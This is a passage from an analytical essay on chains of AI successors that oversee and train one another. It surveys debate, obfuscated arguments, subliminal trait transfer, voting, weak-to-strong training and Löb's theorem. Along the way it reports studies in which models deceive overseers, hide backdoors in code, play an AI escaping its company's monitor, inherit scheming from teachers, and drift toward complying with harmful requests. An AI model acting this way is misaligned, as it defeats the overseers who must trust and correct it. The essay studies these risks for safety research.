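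On the shuffling problem, the agent was always less accurate than its amplified version, as the plan requires. But the experiments didn't test audits, and the agents could not gain anything by deceiving their overseers. Christiano and colleagues also say that the results don't show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments are good evidence that the training loop can work on well-defined problems, but almost no evidence about whether it produces trustworthy agents.

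### Is the first agent already dangerous?

Yudkowsky thinks the plan can't start without an AI that is already dangerous. In the version he criticised, AI systems imitate people who think for a day, and enormous numbers of these imitations work together. He argues that imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. A Go program whose play scholars can't tell from the nineteenth-century master Shusaku's would be harder to build than one that beats him. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate them without pencil and paper.

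Yudkowsky concludes that an AI able to imitate a good person faithfully would probably be smarter than any human, and that its developers would not yet have any way to align it. They could settle for a rougher imitation, but it might lack the goodness that made the person worth imitating. He thinks the plan will simply fail if it uses weak AIs and will kill people if it uses a superintelligence.

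The objection also applies to first agents that aren't imitations. Developers can already train a model by rating its behaviour, so the first agent is useful to the chain only if it helps them produce a better aligned successor than they could without it. An agent that understands minds and training well enough to do this may also understand them well enough to deceive its overseers.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, but he said his plan didn't need it. The first agents could be much less capable than people and make many mistakes, as long as they weren't searching for ways to achieve something harmful. The FAQ suggests starting with a system that answers questions using what it has learned from a source such as Wikipedia. People would limit how long it could think about each question, so that it couldn't do anything dangerous without their recognising it.

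This is a good reply to the claim that the first agent must be superhuman, because a human and many copies of the agent can build a better successor together. In the 2018 experiments, the starting agent knew nothing. But this only delays the danger, because some later agent in the chain will be the first one able to deceive the team, and the checks have to be good enough by then. Limiting an agent's thinking time also doesn't change what it learned in training, so people still need some evidence that the first agent hasn't already learned something harmful.

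### Trustworthy parts and an untrustworthy whole

Even if A[0] is completely trustworthy, the team of copies might not be. Yudkowsky imagines good people who each carry out one small step of an enormous computation by hand. They could run any program this way, including one that plans a murder, and their goodness wouldn't prevent it because none of them would see what the whole computation was doing.

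Yudkowsky relates this to the philosopher John Searle's story of a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating its symbols. The room as a whole gives fluent answers, but the person inside can't use it to order a meal they would like. Yudkowsky thinks an agent's good intentions only apply to what the agent understands. If a team of simple agents somehow designs a machine using mathematics that none of them understands, they can't tell whether the machine is for good or evil.

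Christiano agrees that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole, but he argues that misalignment arises specifically from processes that search for whatever scores best on some measure. He wants to combine agents in ways that make them more capable without creating such a search. Suppose the doctor asks a thousand copies of A[0] for a recommendation and follows the one she finds most convincing. No copy is trying to manipulate her, but her method selects for persuasiveness, so the recommendation she follows may be persuasive and wrong. This particular danger is much smaller if she has the copies check separate facts instead.

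Nobody knows how to do this reliably for every task. The FAQ lists safe amplification among the most important open problems in Christiano's agenda and mentions two approaches. One is to combine many unreliable answers into a more reliable one, for example by voting. The other is to reduce the number of inputs that could make the whole group behave wildly. One such input might be a strangely compelling argument that spreads from one copy to the next.

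The team both trains and audits the successor, so if the team is untrustworthy, it may train a bad successor and then approve it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A trustworthy team can also fail because a successor's reasoning is too long to check in full. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AIs argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, one AI submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. They narrow their disagreement until it depends on which version of a software library the program uses. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the code.

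This relies on the honest debater finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often prevent this. They had people debate physics questions and found that a debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer without either side knowing where the mistake was. They call these obfuscated arguments.

A debater can build one by choosing a plausible subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim supports his answer, then supports the subclaim in the same way, and so on. If his answer is wrong, he will eventually have assumed enough false subclaims to support it, but he doesn't have to know which ones are false.

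Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above it. His opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but she can't say which one without information about the factors. Finding them is so hard that some encryption systems rely on the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who can see that the two arguments are very different. The arguments in their physics examples were harder to tell apart.

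Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If a team checks 20 steps at random, it has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the argument looks just like a correct one. The team can't solve this by rejecting all long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too, especially when an expert has to justify an intuition to someone without her experience.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments that are short enough to check or robust to a few mistakes. They thought that such arguments could not justify many important decisions, and that this problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

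### A debate that rewards reasonable doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that doesn't require finding the exact flaw in an argument. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. A human judges the claim they reach in the final round.

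The prover earns points when the estimator's probabilities don't fit together and she correctly predicts the direction of his error. Suppose she gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false and still be sure that the whole argument fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will typically be off by about one percentage point. So she gains very little by hiding the flaw, even though he never finds it.

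Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d rounds of splitting:

- An honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost all questions, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits her average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is how often her answers are right and η is a small margin of error.

So a prover who is right 60% of the time can earn at most about 60% of what an honest prover is guaranteed. The first result assumes that a debater can answer every subquestion correctly and that the argument is stable. Stability, measured by ρ, means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing.

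For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be correct has ρ = 1,000, so an honest prover might be guaranteed almost nothing.

The second result doesn't require stability. A dishonest prover can't gain from an unstable argument, but an honest prover may lose if her only argument is unstable. The method therefore protects people from false conclusions but also rejects some true ones.

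The estimator also has to run on a practical amount of computation. The theorem's bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims this factor is more than a billion, so the result is practical only when each claim is split into a few parts. The result also applies to averages over many questions, not to every individual answer, and it assumes that the human judgements in the final round are right. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

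This is progress on obfuscated arguments, but it may not help much with the most important question for a chain, which is whether A[1] will ever turn against its overseers. The claim that it never will has to hold in every important situation. A single exception could make it false, so the obvious argument for it is very unstable. People could look for a more robust argument, based on many independent pieces of evidence about how A[1] works. If they can't find one, the method won't lead them to trust a bad successor, but they won't be able to use it to approve a good one.

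### What a student can learn from unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the training data in any form people can recognise. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything that wasn't a correctly formatted number, then trained a copy of the original model on the sequences. This second model became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal, although the sequences contained neither the instruction nor any mention of owls.

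The experiment also worked with other animals and with trees. It worked with misalignment too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only correct answers with reasoning that appeared aligned, but the student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. The researchers looked through many examples by hand and used other language models to search for signs of the traits, but neither method detected them reliably.

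The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same earlier model.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts with the same parameters as the teacher originally had, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher. To see why in a simple case, suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the original ones by a small change Δ, and let J be the sensitivity of the outputs to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this change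 along Δ is proportional to η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. This holds whether the outputs are about owls or are just numbers.

The theorem doesn't imply that the student's behaviour will change noticeably. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a small addition to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. In one experiment the teacher favoured wolves, and the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, this rose to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's parameters.

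The effect also depended on the student's instructions. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. By using higher ranks, they also found the effect for several animals for which Cloud and colleagues hadn't. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. But they only studied models with public parameters. They couldn't determine why the effect appeared so reliably in models trained through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains them.

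Later experiments support parts of both accounts. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and describes it as a general phenomenon. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that traits pass much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary text carried a trait between models with different designs, so the need for a shared base model may depend on the type of data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves tests on closed frontier models to future work. Nature Asia's summary of the peer-reviewed version of the original study reports that the researchers consider traits such as a favourite animal too simple to show how more complex traits would pass.

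Iterated amplification could easily meet the conditions for subliminal learning. If copies of A[0] produce the training data for A[1], and both come from the same base model, A[1] might inherit a fault that the team could never find by reading the data. If A[0] were scheming, A[1] might start to scheme too, even if A[0] never tried to pass this on. The FAQ doesn't rely on imitation for safety, since the successor must also pass audits. But an audit of behaviour alone could miss a trait that the successor shows only in rare situations. The team might also miss it because its members are copies of the agent that had the fault.

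Developers can reduce the risk by using a different base model for the successor or by training all of its parameters. They may also be able to look for inherited traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method in which one teacher produces training data for several tasks, and researchers train a separate copy of the same model on each task's data. The change that carries the trait is almost the same in every copy, while the changes that teach a skill differ by task. An overseer could therefore compare the copies to look for a trait without knowing what it was, though someone would still have to work out whether it was harmful.

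## How errors add up over many steps

A commenter on Armstrong's post warned that small chances of failure multiply along the chain. In the commenter's example, each link has a 99.9% chance of preserving the right property. After 100 links, the chance that the property has survived is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. After 1,000 links it is about 37%, and after 10,000 it is less than 1 in 20,000.

The same commenter noticed a tradeoff in step size. An agent can check its successor more easily if the successor is only slightly more capable, so each small step is safer. But smaller steps mean more steps, and each one is another chance to fail. Premise 4 is true only if some number of steps keeps both risks low, or if later agents can repair the errors of earlier ones.

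### How large each step should be

A simple model shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose the chain has to cover a capability distance D in n equal steps, and each step has a hazard of

e + c(D/n)ᵏ.

A small hazard is about equal to the probability of failure, but hazards are easier to work with because they can be added across steps. If the total hazard is h, the chain succeeds with probability exp(−h). The constant e is the risk in any step, however small the step, such as somebody loading the wrong version of a model or approving a report without reading it. The other part of the hazard grows with the size of the step, and k determines how fast. If k = 2, a step twice as large adds four times as much of this risk.

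The total hazard over n steps is

ne + cDᵏn¹⁻ᵏ.

For k above 1, setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of steps:

n = D((k − 1)c/e)^(1/k).

With the made-up values D = 10, c = 0.01, k = 2 and e = 0.0001, the best number is 100:

| Steps | Hazard that every step has | Hazard from step size | Chance that the chain fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
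| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 63% |

If k = 1, the total hazard from step size is cD however many steps there are, so each extra step only adds e. If k is below 1, extra steps also increase the hazard from step size. The plan therefore needs checking to get disproportionately easier as the successor gets closer to its overseer. This is plausible for ordinary mistakes, since a good student can follow most of what a slightly better one does but perhaps nothing that a great mathematician does. It is less plausible for deliberate deception, because someone can hide a flaw from a person who is just as clever.

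Even when k is above 1, taking smaller steps can't make the chain arbitrarily safe. For k = 2, the lowest possible total hazard is 2D√(ce), which grows in proportion to the distance. Halving this hazard requires cutting e to a quarter of its value. At some point, people need better checks, or a proof that a step is safe, rather than more steps.

The model assumes that e and c stay the same along the chain. Later links could be more dangerous because the agents' work is stranger, or less dangerous because the overseers are better. The model also treats failure as total and permanent.

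The most important assumption behind multiplying the success rates of each link is that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the overseers' method has a 2% chance of containing a blind spot that lets a bad successor through, and otherwise works perfectly at every link. A chain of 1,000 links then fails 2% of the time, the same as a chain of one. If each link had its own independent 2% chance of failure, the chain would succeed about twice in a billion tries. So a long chain can be much safer than multiplication suggests when its failures have a common cause. But repeating the same check won't reduce that 2%, and a scheming agent might defeat every check at once.

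### Errors that later agents can correct

An agent that has drifted slightly from what people wanted may still build a successor that has drifted less. Let d(t) be the drift of the agent at link t. Suppose each link adds 0.01 of new drift and passes on a fraction r of the old drift:

d(t + 1) = r d(t) + 0.01.

Starting from zero, the drift after 100 links is about 0.1 if r = 0.9, 1 if r = 1, and 26 if r = 1.05. With r = 0.9, the drift levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. With r = 1.05, it eventually doubles every 14 links, so making each link twice as accurate would delay the same outcome by only about 14 links. In a long chain, whether r is above or below 1 matters more than how accurate each link is.

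Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a basin of attraction amounts to saying that r is below 1. But r might depend on how far the agent has already drifted. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants may welcome correction, while one that is very wrong may resist it. In that case small errors shrink, but a single large error could start a drift that nobody corrects. A single number for drift also can't show whether agents are correcting the faults they can see while other faults grow.

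The value of r also depends on how developers train each successor. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* grants that if each agent only imitated the last, small details would get lost, and that nobody should feel comfortable after 100 rounds of this. In Christiano's plan, developers therefore also train each new agent to earn its overseers' approval. This should lower r, because the successor learns from the overseers' judgement as well as the previous agent's behaviour. But the overseers include copies of the previous agent, so its drift can affect their judgement too.

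### Correcting errors by voting

Reliability amplification is Christiano's term for making a group of agents more reliable than its members. The simplest method is a majority vote. If each agent is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three agents in a group of three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With 11 agents, this rises to 98.8%.

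The plan needs something like this because amplification can make agents less reliable. If ten copies contribute to a decision and any one of them can ruin it, a 1% chance of failure per copy becomes almost 10% for the team. Voting can more than make up for this, but only if the copies are reliable enough to begin with. Suppose that three such teams vote on every decision, the vote fails only if at least two teams fail, and the next agent is exactly as reliable as the vote:

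| Chance that the starting agent fails | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 13% |

In this example, the dividing line is about 0.35%. Below it, each round makes the agents more capable and more reliable, while above it, errors grow from round to round. So premise 4 also requires the starting agent, which must already be safe, to be reliable enough for the correction to work.

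Voting fails when agents make the same mistakes, which copies of one agent are likely to do. If each copy is still right 80% of the time overall, but every copy gets the same 10% of questions wrong, no number of votes will make the group right more than 90% of the time. Voting can also make the group less accurate than a single copy. If each copy has a 40% chance of answering a particular question correctly, a majority of 11 will be right about 25% of the time.

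Christiano's version replaces a simple count with a discussion, because real decisions rarely have one correct answer. Three agents talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. This requires good agents to recognise good proposals from the others. If 99 out of 100 possible answers are good but the agents can't tell which of the others' answers are good, the bad answer is as likely to win as any other, and the chance of failure stays at 1%.

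The agents also need roughly equal abilities. If one of them is malicious and much smarter than the rest, it may talk them into a bad decision. Consulting three agents would then nearly triple the chance of failure, because any of the three could be the malicious one. Long plans are harder still, because if the group adopts one agent's plan without understanding it, the others can't step in when that agent goes wrong.

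When a task has none of these complications, voting can work very well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

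The researchers asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For every move, they sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, an answer that wins by k votes is right with probability

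1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of making a million moves correctly without voting is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. When the system was run, it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

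Shared errors were a problem even here. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This barely changed the average error rate but clearly reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong.

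The experiment shows that unreliable parts can form a system that is very reliable over a million steps, so the arithmetic of 0.999ⁿ isn't a decisive objection by itself. But every move had one right answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They say they tested execution, not insight. An agent deciding whether its successor is trustworthy has no such strategy to follow, and its copies may all be wrong for the same reason.

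### Oversight in several stages

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain of overseers would do against opponents that try to get past them. They had language models play four games between a Guard and a Houdini:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) hears two models argue for opposite answers to a question.
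- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor.

They gave each model Elo ratings, which chess players use, for its skill in each role. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini has a 50% chance of success, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers then measured how these ratings rose with a model's general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. From this they calculated the chance that a chain would succeed if each Guard checked a slightly stronger Houdini, which then became the next Guard. Every check has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of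 the chances at each step.

The result depends heavily on which side has the advantage when Guard and Houdini are equally capable. Suppose that the final Houdini is 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If Guards have an 800-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis, a single check succeeds 24% of the time. Five checks of 200 points each succeed 97% of the time individually and 86% of the time together. If neither side has an advantage, a single check succeeds 0.3% of the time and the chain of five only 0.08%, because even a 200-point check fails more often than it succeeds. So splitting the distance helps only if Guards already have the advantage. Engels and colleagues prove that when this advantage is very large, the best chain has steps of about 174 points each.

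For a gap of 400 points, the calculated chance of success in the four real games, using the best number of steps for each, was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in Debate, so even the best result is barely better than guessing. The chance of success generally fell as the gap grew.

Some of the trends in the ratings were encouraging. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not better at persuading the judge of whichever side they argued. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis' ratings rose faster with ability than Guards' did, but only because more capable Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often, not because those backdoors were harder to spot.

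These numbers are too low for anyone to rely on such a chain, but they aren't estimates of how often a real chain would fail. The researchers instructed every Houdini to attack, whereas many successors might not be trying to deceive anyone. They also measured single games and multiplied the results instead of running a real chain. Multiplying assumes that the steps are independent, and the researchers say that dependence between steps could reduce errors or increase them. They add that risk builds up across chains as well as within them. If each chain has a 2% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 35 chains.

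### One jump or a chain

Several teams have built chains of real models and compared them with a single jump from the weakest model to the strongest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a stronger "student" model on labels from a weaker "teacher", some of which were wrong. They then measured the gap between the teacher and a model of the student's size trained on correct labels, and how much of that gap the student closed.

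On chess puzzles, the student closed much less of the gap when it was far larger than its teacher. The researchers therefore tried a chain with two models of intermediate size, each of which labelled the puzzles for the next. With the chain, accuracy kept rising as the student got larger, instead of levelling off as it did with a single jump. In preliminary tests on language tasks, the chain helped only a little, and it didn't help at all in predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

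Burns and colleagues think this pattern makes sense, because larger gaps between supervisor and student weren't a particular problem on the other two tasks. This matches the simple model, in which a chain is useful when k > 1, meaning that one large step adds more error than several small ones. Unfortunately, predicting people's preferences is the task most like alignment, and students there typically closed only about 10% of the performance gap. Smaller steps made no difference on that task.

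In the experiments, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On the preference task, students with much weaker teachers often improved early in training, then got worse as they learned to imitate those mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, so a more capable successor may lower r for errors of this kind.

In later work on chess puzzles, the chain helped much more when the researchers filtered out bad labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether its answer was correct. They kept only the answers that this network trusted most, and used each student as the next teacher. The chain ran from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. The largest model then solved this share of the test puzzles:

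| How the largest model trained | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One jump from the smallest model, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| Correct answers from the puzzle database | 40.0% |
| One jump from the smallest model, filtered | 44.1% |
| One jump from the 8-billion-parameter model, filtered | 46.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 48.2% |

In this experiment, a good check at every link let improvements build up instead of errors. The chain gained four percentage points with the filter and one without it. Filtered answers worked better than the database's own answers mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. Some moves that the database counted as wrong were actually better, but this mattered little. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but used the database's moves, the result of one filtered jump from the smallest model fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%.

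However, the filter had to learn from puzzles with known answers. About 95% of the moves it kept were correct when the new puzzles were similar to those it had learned from. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that such filters got worse when the type of task changed. A filter for signs of untrustworthiness would have no large database of correct answers to learn from, and each new agent may change the task.

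Training through a chain of models can also work less well than a single jump from a small model to a large one. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems. The student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every word or part of a word. A small teacher that had already practised maths could improve a much larger student, and the student always ended up better than its teacher. When the smallest model taught the largest directly, the student reached 77.7% accuracy. Every chain through intermediate models peaked at a lower accuracy than the direct jump to a student of the same size, even though the intermediate teachers were better at maths than the smallest model.

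The formula that Bao and colleagues fitted to their results suggests why. Of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one taught better. A teacher with 3 billion parameters would have to make about 40% fewer mistakes than one with 0.5 billion to be equally useful to a large student. The intermediate models were better than the smallest one, but not by enough to make up for their size. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences may be noise, although the differences were in the same direction for all the chains.

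Whether a chain of small steps works better than a single large jump therefore depends on the task, the training method and the quality of the checks. All three studies measured skill, and a student can become better at chess or maths without becoming more trustworthy.

### Drift in models that train on their own output

Several recent studies have measured whether a model stays safe as it improves itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters for 200 steps, using a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every 10 steps, they tested how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. Both models gradually became less safe, and the researchers describe the decline as cumulative. Nothing in the training data encouraged harm, but the models were practising coding rather than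 safe behaviour.

They also found a decline when the model's parameters didn't change. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. An overseer that checked only the parameters would have missed the change.

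*SEABench* (2026) criticises this study for comparing agents before and after self-improvement without showing that it caused the individual failures, some of which may have been due to chance or something else. The criticism is fair, especially for the notes, since other long instructions about coding might have had a similar effect. It applies less to the gradual decline over 200 steps, which chance would be unlikely to produce in both models.

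Training on apparently harmless feedback can have a similar effect. In one experiment in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models began by refusing every harmful request, and a simulated reader reacted positively to whatever they produced, so at first it was praising refusals. The reader's messages had to be harmless and couldn't ask the model to relax any safety rule. The models still lost their safety training, which the paper calls very surprising.

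Drift may also occur among agents that only talk to one another. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents in a closed group that went along with dangerous requests they would normally refuse, and some of them called this academic exploration. The paper suggests that the growing conversation outweighed their original instructions. Its evidence comes from selected conversation logs, so it is weaker than a controlled experiment. But a team of copies that spends months checking a successor would also produce very long conversations.

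These results show that safe behaviour doesn't pass reliably from one version of a model to the next by default, even when nobody is trying to undermine it. They don't show that r must be above 1 in a chain with good overseers. The self-training runs rewarded things other than safety and took no steps to preserve it, whereas in Christiano's plan a team checks each agent and trains it to accept correction.

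It also matters which earlier agent the overseers use for comparison. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) defines safety degradation as a fall in how likely a model is to refuse harmful requests, measured against the original model rather than the previous version. Suppose overseers accept a successor if it refuses at most one percentage point less often than its predecessor. A hundred successors in a row could each lose one point and pass, and the last might refuse nothing. If the overseers compared each successor with the original instead, they would reject the second one. Overseers can easily make this comparison for refusals, which they can count in the same way for any model, but corrigibility is much harder to compare because the hundredth agent may reveal a lack of it only in situations that the first agent could never have been in.

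## Whether an agent can prove that its successor is safe

Overseers can test a successor only in the situations they think of, but a proof can cover every situation of a given kind. If each agent could prove that its successor was safe, and the proofs rested on true assumptions, errors would not build up however long the chain of successors became. In about 2013, researchers at MIRI began to study whether an agent could do this. They found that a theorem of logic rules out the most natural method.

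### Trusting an agent whose choices are unpredictable

Someone watching a strong chess program usually can't predict its next move. If she could, she would play as well as it does. She can still predict that it will win, because she knows it is good at searching for winning moves. An agent approving a more capable successor is in a similar position. It has to base its trust on how the successor makes choices, without knowing what those choices will be.

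MIRI's researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who doubted that authors could portray minds much smarter than their own. They also describe some agents as "tiling". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent with them isn't motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. Under the paper's definition of trust, one agent trusts another if it could modify the other but would rather not. This covers both an agent's trust in its later self and its trust in a separate successor.

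They add that a good property will rarely tile alone. If an agent stays honest only because it is careful about changing itself, that carefulness has to last too. Tiling also doesn't make an agent safe, since an agent that wants only paperclips has reason to keep wanting them. A proof that a property tiles would support the inductive step, but people would still have to make the first agent safe.

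### Löb's theorem

Suppose A[0] controls the gates of a dam and opens them only when it has proved that this is safe. Its proofs all use a theory T, a fixed set of assumptions and rules of reasoning that includes arithmetic and facts about the dam. A[0] wants to hand the gates over to A[1], which is much faster and follows the same rule. A[0] can't predict when A[1] will open the gates, so it tries to prove in general that A[1] will open them only when this is safe.

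Let φ be the sentence "opening the gates on Tuesday is safe", and write □φ for "T proves φ". A[0] can read A[1]'s code, so it knows that A[1] will open the gates on Tuesday exactly if □φ. To conclude that A[1]'s decision will be safe, it needs to prove

□φ → φ,

which means "if T proves that opening the gates is safe, then it is safe". This looks trivial, because A[0] already relies on T for every decision it makes. But according to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove □φ → φ only if T can prove φ itself. So A[0] can approve A[1]'s decision about Tuesday only if it could already prove that opening the gates on Tuesday is safe. If a storm is due on Wednesday and T proves that opening the gates then would flood a village, A[0] can't prove that A[1] will keep them shut unless T contradicts itself.

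The theorem follows from three facts about T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If T proves a sentence, T also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
- T can prove that this always works, so it proves □p → □□p for any sentence p.
- T can prove that it combines proofs correctly. If it proves both p and "p implies q", then it proves q.

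The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ", or in symbols □L → φ. Mathematicians can build such sentences in any theory that includes enough arithmetic. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. All the following steps take place inside T.

1. Suppose for a moment that T proves L. Then T also proves □L, because it can check the proof.
2. L and □L together imply φ, so T proves φ as well. This gives □L → □φ.
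3. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is just L, so T has now proved L without any further assumption.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. Together with step 3, this gives φ.

These steps work for any sentence φ. If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. The theorem shows that T can't prove this unless T is inconsistent, and this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

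Limiting the length of A[1]'s proofs doesn't solve the problem, because Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem in 2016 for agents with limited computing power. The problem also extends beyond agents that prove theorems. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science build on a few standard logics of knowledge and belief, some of which assume that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that these logics become inconsistent once agents can think about sentences like L, and proposes two replacements.

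Despite this obstacle, A[1] may be safe, and people may have good reason to trust it. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic without having proved its consistency from arithmetic alone. Similarly, an engineer who believes T can conclude that A[1]'s proofs are right, but she relies on an assumption that isn't in T. An agent that accepts only what T proves can't use that assumption, so it can't reach the same conclusion, even about an exact copy of itself.

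### Trust that runs out

One way around this is to give A[0] a stronger theory than A[1]. Let T₀ be T, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve a successor. Giving A[0] infinitely many levels doesn't help, because it would still have to choose a particular level for A[1], such as the millionth, and the chain would end a million agents later.

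The descent is less of a problem for alignment by induction than it seems. Clymer's chain of doublings needs only twelve links to reach a thousand years of work, so A[0] could start with twelve levels, and someone who believes T probably has no good reason to doubt T₁₂. It is a serious problem for an agent that reconsiders its own design without limit and uses up a level each time. Each agent also has to trust fewer proofs than its predecessor, which is awkward when the plan is to make it more capable.

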